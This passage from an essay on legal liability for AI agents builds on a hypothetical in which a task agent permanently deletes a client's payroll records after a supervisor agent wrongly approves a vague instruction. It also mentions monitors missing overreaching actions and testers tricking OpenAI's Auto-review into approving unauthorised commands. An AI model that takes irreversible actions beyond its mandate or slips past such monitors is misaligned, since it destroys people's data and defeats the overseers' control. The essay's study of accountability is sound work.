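Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, draws a similar boundary in *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026). He argues that the law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, and that harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control". The Hugging Face break-in is one of the events that prompted the essay. The payroll deletion looks like an ordinary mistake in delegated work. The agent was doing its assigned job, on files its deployer had let it access, and misjudged what the job included.

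The comparison with animals is less helpful for deciding who the owner is. A dog usually has one keeper, and the breeder plays no further part in its behaviour after the sale. An AI developer may keep changing an agent that a deployer is already using, and the supervisor supplier can change what its product treats as permission. Farrar writes that both hospitals and manufacturers can be liable for AI systems in the pit bull category. If liability follows control, the developer and the supplier should bear some of it, to the extent that they kept control.

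### What a deployer cannot inspect

The main objection to making deployers answer is that they cannot examine much of what they buy. The payroll company could read the supervisor's settings and perhaps its written rules, but it had no practical way to learn how the model would apply those rules to "clean up old files". Even the people who build these systems cannot predict every decision. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that this creates a difficulty for the law, because the harmful path may be one that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Yao would keep the ordinary rules for products when the AI is purely a tool, but would treat cases differently when a person and an AI plan together. The payroll company's loose instruction left much of the planning to the agent, so Ferguson's comparison with a tool does not settle who should pay.

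Defenders of deployer liability reply that a company does not need to understand a product to manage the risk of using it. It can choose another product, restrict what the agent can do, insure against the loss, or not use agents for that work, though some of these options are better than others.

Restricting the agent is the most reliable safeguard, because it works even if the company knows nothing about the model. The payroll company could have had the agent move old files to a holding folder for 30 days, and a clerk could have restored the client's records from there. But a company that has to erase expired personal data needs something that can erase it, and a restriction strict enough to rule out every mistake would also stop the agent doing its job.

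Choosing well is harder, since it depends on information that suppliers may not publish. In the earlier example, a payroll company that cannot compare the two supervisor agents will probably buy the cheaper one, even if it has to pay for its clients' losses. Suppliers could solve this by offering to cover the losses themselves and adding the expected amount to their prices. The product that was cheaper would then cost $40,000 and the other $30,000, so the company could choose correctly without inspecting either. But this works only if suppliers know their own miss rates and are willing to accept the risk.

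Insurance would help with a different weakness of deployer liability. A small payroll company might be unable to pay $500,000, and a client that wins its case against a bankrupt company may get very little. Insurance would give the client a better chance of being paid, and the insurer could demand backups or limits on access before agreeing to cover the company. To set a price, however, the insurer would need much the same information about failures that the deployer lacks.

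A company considering an agent for the first time can realistically decline to use one. Declining becomes harder as competitors cut costs with agents, or as suppliers build agents into software the company already uses. Even then, the company can usually keep an agent away from its most valuable records.

The reply is therefore convincing for harms a deployer could have prevented with a backup or tighter access. It is weaker where the deployer took those precautions and a hidden fault in the supervisor agent caused the harm anyway. Making the deployer pay would still compensate the client, but the deployer could have done little more to prevent the loss. Weil (2026) proposes changing the law so that AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

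### The payroll company's position

The client's simplest claim is probably for breach of contract. If the payroll company promised to keep the records safe, it broke that promise when the records disappeared, whether the mistake was made by a clerk, the task agent or the supervisor agent. If the company promised only to take reasonable care, the client would have to show that it failed to do so. The contract might also cap what the company owes, perhaps at a year's fees.

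A claim that the company was careless would rest first on its own decisions. It gave a vague instruction to an agent that could permanently delete a client's records. If it also had no backup, it was relying on the supervisor agent to catch every serious mistake. The company can fairly point out that it paid for a safety check when it might have had none, but a holding folder for deleted records or a nightly backup would have protected the client even if the check failed.

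The supervisor's mistake does little to reduce the company's responsibility for the deletion. The supervisor treated "clean up old files" as permission. If it was right, the company authorised the deletion and is directly responsible. If it was wrong, the agent went beyond its instructions, but used access the company had given it. The client had no part in the decision in either case.

The payroll company has a better argument against the supplier, whose product approved an irreversible deletion on the basis of four vague words. That could justify splitting the loss between the two companies, but not leaving the client unpaid in the meantime. How much the payroll company recovers depends largely on its contract with the supplier. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to the price of a subscription, the payroll company could owe its client $500,000 and recover only a few thousand.

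## The view that developers and supervisor suppliers should answer

The payroll company had no practical way to learn how its supervisor agent would interpret "clean up old files", but the supplier could have tested this. Some people therefore want the developer of the task agent and the supplier of the supervisor agent to be liable, though not necessarily instead of the deployer. They worry that if only deployers pay, the companies best able to reduce errors will have too little reason to do so.

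### What suppliers know and can change

A supplier can run thousands of test cases before it sells a supervisor agent, while a deployer learns about the agent's mistakes one at a time, usually after the damage. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of the cases in which an agent went further than its user intended, so it let through about one in ten. They wrote artificial cases for these tests because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. A single payroll company would see even fewer such actions to learn from.

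A supplier can also correct a fault for every customer at once. Suppose that spending $200,000 to make a supervisor agent handle vague clean-up instructions better would save each of 10,000 customers $100 a year in losses. No customer would pay for the work alone, but together they would save $1 million a year. Supporters of liability hope that it will push AI companies into a "race to the top" on safety, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* concedes that they have a point.

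Suppliers also encourage customers to depend on the product. OpenAI describes Auto-review as replacing manual approval at the edge of the sandbox. A company that stops asking a clerk for that approval is using the product as its supplier intended.

The developer of the task agent made no promise to catch mistakes, so the case against it depends on the agent's design. An agent that asked before permanently deleting anything would have prevented the payroll loss even without a supervisor. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent is defective if it lacks adequate guardrails or does not require human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. Where agents from several developers work together, Srinivasan (2026) suggests that lawmakers could presume the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it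 proves otherwise.

In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), Rossini sees essential gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Criminal law has one such gap. Stanciuc reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. In civil cases, claimants may struggle to prove fault. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while people are still working out what careful companies do. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable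 care. The European Union has already adopted strict liability for some kinds of damage.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. It replaces a directive from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the rules, this includes software supplied over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's system under its own brand also counts as one.

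The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the 9th, but a correction in May 2026 changed it. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, but a software update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new one. Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Germany's law applies from that day and expressly covers software and AI, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

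A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can be expected to use the product and which other products they are likely to use with it. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a supervisor agent is similar. A claimant can therefore point to the supervisor agent's failure itself as evidence of a defect. Not every miss is a defect, though, because the public may not be entitled to expect a supervisor agent that never errs.

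Only individuals, not companies, have a right to compensation, although an insurer or someone else who has taken over a person's claim can bring it. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the destruction of data not used professionally.

Suppose a family's task agent permanently deletes their photographs after a supervisor agent approves the command. The family could claim the cost of restoring them. If they presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court would have to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as the record of the supervisor agent's decision. The order could cover only what was necessary and proportionate, and the court could protect trade secrets.

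The directive also makes the family's case easier to prove. The court would presume a defect if the supplier failed to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the family established a defect and the damage was typical of it, the court would presume that the defect caused the damage. If the technology still made proof excessively difficult, the family would need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage, and would not have to explain how the AI worked. The supplier could try to rebut each of these presumptions.

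A supplier cannot use a contract to exclude this liability to the victim. It also does not owe less because a third party was at fault too, although a court may reduce the award if the family's own careless instruction contributed to the loss. One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be hard to argue if the supplier's own tests had shown the problem.

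The payroll client would get nothing under these rules, because it is a company and it used the records for work. A self-employed bookkeeper would also get nothing, since the directive excludes data that a person uses even partly for professional purposes. If the deletion delayed the wages of the client's employees, they could not claim for the delay alone, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protections with JPMorgan Chase's October 2026 warning that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses.

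In the EU the client would therefore have to rely on its contract or on national law outside the directive. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring them back, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

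### Purely financial loss in American law

An American client would have a different problem, because US courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. The rule keeps one mistake from producing an almost unlimited number of claims. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied it to a gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses that had lost customers could not recover their lost income from the gas company in negligence.

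The same court made an exception in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), where it let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose slow building work had cost it business, although the contractor's agreement was with the restaurant's landlord. The work directly concerned the restaurant, and the contractor could easily foresee the harm. The payroll client has a weaker case, because the supervisor's supplier sold a general product, not one meant for this client.

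The client might argue instead that the deletion damaged its property. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether losing data counts as physical damage. Even if the client won that argument, it would have to prove that the supplier or developer was careless. California's AB 316 only bars a defence, so it leaves the rule on financial loss in place.

The rule also affects the payroll company, because it generally prevents a business from suing a supplier in negligence for losses that their contract already deals with. The payroll company would probably have to accept the terms it had agreed to.

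### *Mobley v. Workday*

Job applicants suing the software company Workday have used another legal argument to try to hold a supplier liable. Federal employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, with "agent" in its older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools and was turned down every time. In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of his discrimination claim to go ahead in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024).

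The court accepted that Workday could be such an agent if the allegations were true. Employers had allegedly delegated to its tools the traditional work of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. According to the passages quoted in Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying the employers' criteria. The court contrasted this with a spreadsheet program, whose maker is not an employer's agent if the employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40.

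Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the same distinction has shaped the later rulings. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide action for applicants aged 40 and over, but only for those whose applications had gone through Workday's AI. Screening on criteria the employer chose does not count. In the payroll case, a similar distinction would make the supplier responsible if its built-in rules led the supervisor agent to treat the instruction as permission, and the payroll company responsible if it had written an exception for clean-up commands.

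The case is still a long way from a final decision, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. In June 2026 it refused to dismiss claims under California's employment discrimination law, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July it refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims. It will hear the applicants' request for a full class action on 9 March 2027.

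*Mobley* would not help the payroll client much even if the applicants won, because the ruling depends on laws that specifically cover employers' agents and have nothing to do with deleted business records. Outside such laws, an agent normally has to compensate a stranger only if it broke its own duty to that person, so the rule on financial loss would still apply.

The case also shows that claimants may gain little from a supplier's knowledge of its own errors. In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday could keep its bias testing of one tool confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom points out that employers cannot count on those results to defend their own decisions either.

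### A promise to protect someone else

Unlike other software companies, the supplier of a supervisor agent sells protection. American courts have long had a rule for people who take on protecting others. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law on civil wrongs, covers anyone who provides a service to one person and should recognise that it is necessary to protect a third person or that person's things. A typical example is an insurer that inspects a factory for safety. If the provider is careless and physical harm results, it is liable to the third person if any one of three conditions is met.

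- **The carelessness increased the risk.** Courts usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the provider had done nothing. Without the supervisor agent, the task agent would probably have deleted the files anyway, so the client would have difficulty here.
- **The provider took over a duty that its customer owed to the third person.** The payroll company had a duty to look after the client's records. The supplier would reply that it only helped with that duty and never took it over.
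- **The harm happened because someone relied on the service.** This is the client's best argument. If the payroll company stopped asking a clerk to approve deletions because it had a supervisor agent, its reliance removed a safeguard that might have worked.

The client would still need to prove that the supplier was careless, and one wrong approval does not prove that. The client's case would be stronger if the supplier knew that its product often treated vague instructions as permission and had done nothing about it. The requirement of physical harm is a greater obstacle because a court may not regard deleted data as physical damage. Section 324A would fit much better if a supervisor agent had approved a command that started a factory machine and injured a worker.

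### Kraakman's test for gatekeepers

Whether suppliers should be liable is partly a policy question, and the law professor Reinier Kraakman offered a way to approach it in a 1986 article on "gatekeepers", people such as accountants and lawyers who can prevent a client's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. He argued that making gatekeepers liable is likely to work only under four conditions.

| Kraakman's condition | The payroll supervisor |
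|---|---|
| Penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter enough serious misconduct | Partly true. A payroll company with assets has good reason to be careful, but one that would go bankrupt has less to lose. |
| Gatekeepers lack enough private reason to act | Probably true. A supplier wants a good reputation, but customers notice false alarms at once and may not discover misses for months. |
| Gatekeepers can prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else the market offers | Doubtful. A customer may be able to loosen the settings, change supplier or do without a supervisor agent. |
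| The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost | True for some errors. Testing vague instructions is fairly cheap, but finding out whether every folder has a backup needs the customer's help. |

Kraakman was mainly concerned with people who want to do wrong and look for a lenient gatekeeper. The payroll company did not want to lose its client's records, but it might still prefer a lenient supervisor agent because it dislikes interruptions. A supplier that was liable for every miss would have to worry about settings it did not choose. The theory therefore gives stronger support for making suppliers answer for errors under their own default rules than for errors that a customer's changes made possible. The *Mobley* court similarly distinguished Workday's AI from employers' criteria.

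### Warnings and contract terms

Suppliers do not promise that their supervisor agents will catch everything. OpenAI says in its documentation that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and tells customers to use it alongside good sandbox design and monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands the user had not authorised.

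A payroll company that had read such a warning would struggle to claim that the supplier had promised perfect protection, or that its own reliance was reasonable if it kept no backup. The warning is weaker against the client, who probably never saw it. It may even help the client, because it shows that the supplier knew about the risk. Under the EU directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

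A specific warning should also count for more than a general one. "It can make mistakes" is true of any safety product and does not help a customer decide which actions still need a person's approval. A supplier that published its supervisor's miss rate for irreversible deletions, and advised customers to keep a backup for that reason, would have a much better argument that the customer knowingly accepted the risk.

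Contracts usually limit liability more directly. OpenAI's standard business terms in 2023, for example, capped each side's liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. On similar terms, the payroll company would recover only a small part of the $500,000. OpenAI also promised to cover losses from outsiders' claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but an indemnity like that would not cover deleted payroll records.

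A deployer can try to negotiate better terms. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests asking vendors for an indemnity against harm from an agent's unauthorised actions. It also expects vendors to disclaim liability and to make human oversight a condition of the contract. That condition would be hard to defend in a contract for a supervisor agent sold as a replacement for human approval, because the customer would still need the person it had paid to replace.

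The client never agreed to any of these terms. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that an agreement between a business and its vendor does not bind consumers or regulators. Such an agreement generally does not bind other companies that did not sign it either. But this helps the client little if it has no claim against the supplier.

### Whether liability would drive supervisor agents off the market

The main practical objection is that a company liable for every miss might stop selling supervisor agents, leaving everyone less safe. Illinois lawmakers had a similar worry about insurers that carry out safety inspections. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the state's Supreme Court held an insurer liable for careless inspections at a building site where a hoist had fallen and killed several workers. The legislature later gave such insurers immunity. One argument for this immunity is that an insurer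 can otherwise avoid liability by not inspecting.

For supervisor agents, the objection depends on who else is liable. In the earlier example, a supplier that covered losses would charge $30,000 a year for the better product, including $5,000 to cover the errors that got through. If clients would lose $60,000 a year without a supervisor agent, a payroll company that had to pay for those losses would still buy it. A payroll company that did not have to pay would notice only the higher price and might buy nothing. Liability for suppliers therefore works better alongside liability for deployers than in place of it.

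The same figures apply to developers that include a supervisor agent with their task agent. If the law made companies pay only for a supervisor agent's misses, a developer that included one would owe $5,000 a year and a developer that left it out would owe nothing, so the rule would penalize the safer product. If developers had to pay for the harm their task agents caused with or without a supervisor agent, including one would cut the bill from $60,000 to $5,000. The objection is therefore much weaker against a rule that also covers task agents than against one that covers only supervisor agents, where it is strong.

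A harder problem is that one faulty update can affect many customers at once. If a supervisor agent began to misread a common phrase and 2,000 clients each lost $500,000 before anyone noticed, the total would be $1 billion. A large AI company might survive that, but a small specialist would not, and its customers' clients would not get their money. That might leave the market to large developers checking their own agents, with supervisor agents that are more likely than another company's to share the task agent's blind spots.

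Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making suppliers liable only for carelessness, or by setting a cap well above a year's fees. The EU directive contains a narrower solution for small software companies whose product becomes a component of someone else's. It lets the larger manufacturer agree in advance not to recover its losses from the small company. Such an agreement could protect a small supplier from the developer's claims, but victims could still claim against both companies.

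## The view that a named person or the board should answer

A company that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but it can act only through its people. The payroll company had bought a supervisor agent and arranged for alerts to reach an employee, who didn't open the important one. Supporters of named ownership argue that someone inside the organisation must have the duty and the power to stop an agent, because otherwise a supervisor agent's warnings might be ignored.

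### Why a warning needs an owner

A supervisor agent can block an action by itself, but anything it escalates has to wait for a person. When Claude Code's auto mode pauses after repeated blocks, someone has to decide whether the agent may continue. If a company sends these questions to an inbox shared by ten people, each may assume another will answer. An employee who knows they are responsible for the agent can't assume that.

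The owner also has to decide, before anything goes wrong, which folders the agent can reach, which actions need approval and whether there is a backup. The department that uses the agent and the technical staff who install it can easily leave these decisions to each other. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* recommends a named owner for each agent's behaviour, "not just its benefits". A manager who takes credit for the hours an agent saves would then also have to answer for any data it deletes.

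In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked an international panel about a related statement: "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 29 experts answered and that 72 per cent agreed, 17 per cent strongly. A further 17 per cent disagreed to some degree, and 10 per cent took neither side. Chesterman, who was on the panel, described the danger this way: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as autonomous might be fine when little was at stake.

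The article about the panel recommends naming a human accountable for every decision. The vote supports this only indirectly, because someone could agree that agents are not autonomous decision makers and still want the whole company to answer for them. The same article advises organisations to "Govern the system, not the agent", so that developers and deployers share responsibility.

Naming an owner doesn't settle who compensates the client, since few employees could pay $500,000. It may strengthen the client's claim against the payroll company, because English law can make a company vicariously liable for an employee but not for software. If the owner owed the client a duty of care and carelessly ignored an alert, the client could have a claim that would not exist if the company had assigned nobody. This might tempt a company to leave the post empty, although failing to put anyone in charge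 of an agent that can delete client records could itself be careless.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued detailed guidance on these questions in January 2026. It is voluntary and creates no new liability. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them both "remain accountable" for what the agents do. IMDA suggests dividing the work inside an organisation among four groups:

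- Senior decision makers, including board members, set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalation.
- Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people how to use them.
- Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses.
- Users follow the company's policies, attend training and report problems promptly.

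Under this division of responsibility, the payroll company's leaders would answer for letting an agent reach client records at all, and the product team for how it tested the agent. The employee who typed "clean up old files" would answer for whether they had used the agent as their training advised, if they had any training.

A division like this can leave gaps between the groups. IMDA describes PwC Singapore's report-drafting system in a May 2026 revision of the framework. To address such gaps, PwC makes one "use case owner" accountable for responsible use and for checking that suitable human oversight is in place. Separate teams assess the risks and build the system, and subject specialists approve the drafts. The owner therefore has to make sure that the others' work together provides a working safeguard, but doesn't have to do all of it.

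IMDA advises organisations to require a person's approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. If the payroll company had followed this advice, the deletion would have waited for a person's approval whatever the supervisor agent decided. IMDA recommends using agents that monitor other agents in addition to human oversight. For serious alerts, it suggests halting the task agent until someone has reviewed what happened, and the May version adds that systems should refuse actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. With that default, an unread message delays the work instead of leaving a loss undiscovered, as it did in the payroll case.

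The May version also suggests that companies can check whether human overseers are paying attention by tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. A very low rate of rejections and changes may mean that the overseers approve everything, but it can also mean that the proposals were good. OpenAI's Auto-review denied very few of the requests it examined, and a careful person might have done the same. To tell careful approval from habit, a company would need to slip in some requests it knows to be harmful and count how many the reviewer catches.

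### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

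Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

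Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them earlier that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. They would cover an agent that decided which of the client's employees to promote, but probably not the payroll agent, because tidying files is not a high-risk use.

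A supervisor agent cannot be the overseer that these articles require, because Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings. Article 26 uses the same term for those the deployer assigns to oversight. A supervisor agent can still help the overseer, for example by pointing out unusual behaviour or stopping the system when the overseer is away. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, but oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

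A deployer could therefore plausibly let a supervisor agent handle routine approvals while a trained employee checked a sample of its decisions and had the power to switch off both agents. The deployer would be in a weaker position if that employee saw only the supervisor agent's reports, because those would leave out whatever the agent had missed. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, so an AI's agreement could not replace the second person's.

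The Act requires deployers to appoint people to oversee AI systems, but fines for breaching Article 26 fall on the deployer, not on the employee it chose as overseer.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

Directors rarely see individual alerts, but they can make sure that someone in the company does. An article from the World Economic Forum (2026) argues that boards are now deciding, "often blindly", where human judgement ends and a machine's authority begins. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it.

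The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any system that reports risks to them, or if they set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders who sue have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness.

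*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what a complete failure of board oversight might look like. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, although managers had received several warnings. The company pointed to its safety manuals and to inspectors' visits to its factories. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because these measures did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

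The same reasoning could apply to supervisor agents. Keeping client records safe is about as central to a payroll company as food safety is to an ice cream maker. If the board bought a supervisor agent and never asked what it missed or who read its alerts, the purchase alone might not count as a board-level system. A board that received regular reports on both would probably have met its duty, even if the supervisor agent failed.

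A lawsuit over one client's lost records would still probably fail. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a similar claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had used its product to get into its customers' systems. The court thought that poor reporting to the board was not the same as bad faith. It also noted that the shareholders had not accused the company of breaking the law. Successful claims of this kind usually include that accusation. Any money shareholders win normally goes to the company, so the payroll client would get none of it directly.

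### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulators can act against individual managers without proving bad faith. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, a regulator can penalise the manager, but must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

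The TSB case resembles the problem of relying on a supplier's safety product. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' data to a new computer platform that its sister company Sabis had built and would run. The platform failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance from Sabis that Sabis was ready to operate the platform.

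A payroll company would normally fall outside this regime, but the case suggests how personal accountability could work for supervisor agents. The regulator expected Abarca to test a supplier's assurances before the bank depended on them, not to find every fault in the software. A senior manager could similarly ask a supplier for its miss rate on irreversible deletions, and insist on a backup if the supplier had no answer. TSB's fine was almost 600 times the size of Abarca's, so his accountability added to the company's rather than replacing it.

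The comparison is also limited because the employee who receives a supervisor agent's alerts may have less power than Abarca did. He was a senior executive with a budget, a staff and the standing to object to the move, and the employee may have none of these.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the main danger of named ownership in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the source of the term that Passi and Singh use. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

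One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and early accounts focused on their mistakes. But other people had designed the panel and planned the training that the operators relied on.

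In a more recent example, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but investigators found that the employee had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention, a well-known problem when people watch automated systems. Before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors charged the employee but not the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The employee was at fault, but Uber had designed the job in a way that made inattention likely.

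Psychological research suggests that people may blame the human even when the company doesn't encourage them to. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI shared responsibility for a moral failure, people shifted responsibility towards the human, even when they were that human themselves. An owner who accepts the blame may therefore be no more guilty than one who disputes it.

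Workers already describe something similar. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had regularly used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system.

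The doctors still made the final decisions and used AI as an assistant. In finance, the systems approved or refused loans, and workers had to explain the results to customers. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Some workers knew of circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster, but had little way to record them or change the decision. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations in which workers remain answerable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the AI.

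In the management group, people could often depart from the system's recommendations, but doing so had drawbacks. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team, while following the recommendation needed little explanation. An agent's owner has the same problem. If the owner stops an agent that a supervisor agent has cleared, and nothing turns out to be wrong, colleagues may want to know why the work is late. An owner who expects trouble for stopping the agent is unlikely to use their formal authority to do it.

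The study is small, and all the workers who had to explain an AI's decisions were in finance, so it can't separate the effects of the role from those of the industry. It also didn't examine people who own autonomous agents. It does show that a worker can be made to answer for a system whose decisions they can't change, which is Elish's central claim.

The objection also applies to prevention. Disciplining the employee named as owner costs a company much less than restricting its agents, hiring more reviewers or replacing a poor supervisor agent. If blaming that employee satisfies clients and regulators, the company can appoint a new owner and leave the cause of the accident in place.

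### When ownership is fair

Defenders of named ownership can accept all of this and still hold the owner responsible, provided that the company gives the owner what the job requires. Passi and Singh's recommendation and Article 26 both support this condition. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a study of how decision support affects overseers' sense of responsibility, recommends designing oversight so that people have the knowledge and causal influence that moral responsibility requires. For the owner of an agent, that means authority, time, information and a manageable workload.

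The owner needs authority to stop the agent immediately, without asking the department that depends on it, and protection from criticism if a reasonable stop turns out to be unnecessary. The owner also needs a say in what the agent can access. The payroll owner might have been able to switch the agent off but not to remove its access to client records, and removing that access would have prevented the loss.

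The payroll owner's most obvious problem was that the alert arrived 40 minutes after the deletion, so opening it immediately would not have prevented it. Stuff (2026) describes this as a common arrangement, in which people are officially "in the loop" but review what an agent did only after a problem appears. The company could have required approval before permanent deletions. It could also have kept deleted files in a holding folder, so that the owner could restore the records that afternoon despite the late alert.

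The alert also had to contain enough information to act on. "Clean-up task completed, 1,204 files removed" looks like good news, while "The agent permanently deleted a current client's payroll records, and there is no backup" would get most people's immediate attention. In an example from IMDA, Tencent's coding agent explains a complicated command in plain language before asking for approval, and tells the user whether the command will change the original database. A supervisor agent that had mistaken the instruction for permission might not have recognised the deletion as a problem, so a useful warning might have had to come from a simpler check, such as a rule that reports any deletion in a client folder.

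Whether an owner's workload is manageable depends partly on how many alerts they receive and how long each takes to review. Suppose the payroll owner was responsible for 20 agents, each of which produced six alerts a day, and a proper review took five minutes. The reviews would take ten hours a day. If other work left the owner two hours for reviews, they could review 24 of the 120 alerts. Unless the system ranked the alerts well, an urgent one would have a one-in-five chance of getting a proper review that day. The company would have to reduce the number of alerts, add reviewers or make the agents wait when nobody had replied, because the owner couldn't solve the problem by being more diligent.

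The payroll owner's responsibility depends on which of these conditions the company met. If the alert was clear and one of three that day, and the owner ignored it to finish something less important, the owner failed at the job and can fairly be criticized. Even then, the owner did not cause the original deletion, but would be responsible for what a prompt response could still have prevented, such as the loss of a second client's files an hour later.

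If the alert was vague and one of 120, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. That might be the manager who assigned 20 agents to one person, or an executive who removed the clerk's approval without asking how the new arrangement would work. The board should answer if it never asked whether anyone could act on the alerts. A company that names an owner should also record who decides that owner's powers and workload, so that an accident investigation does not stop at the person who received the alert.

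## The view that existing law leaves a gap and needs new rules

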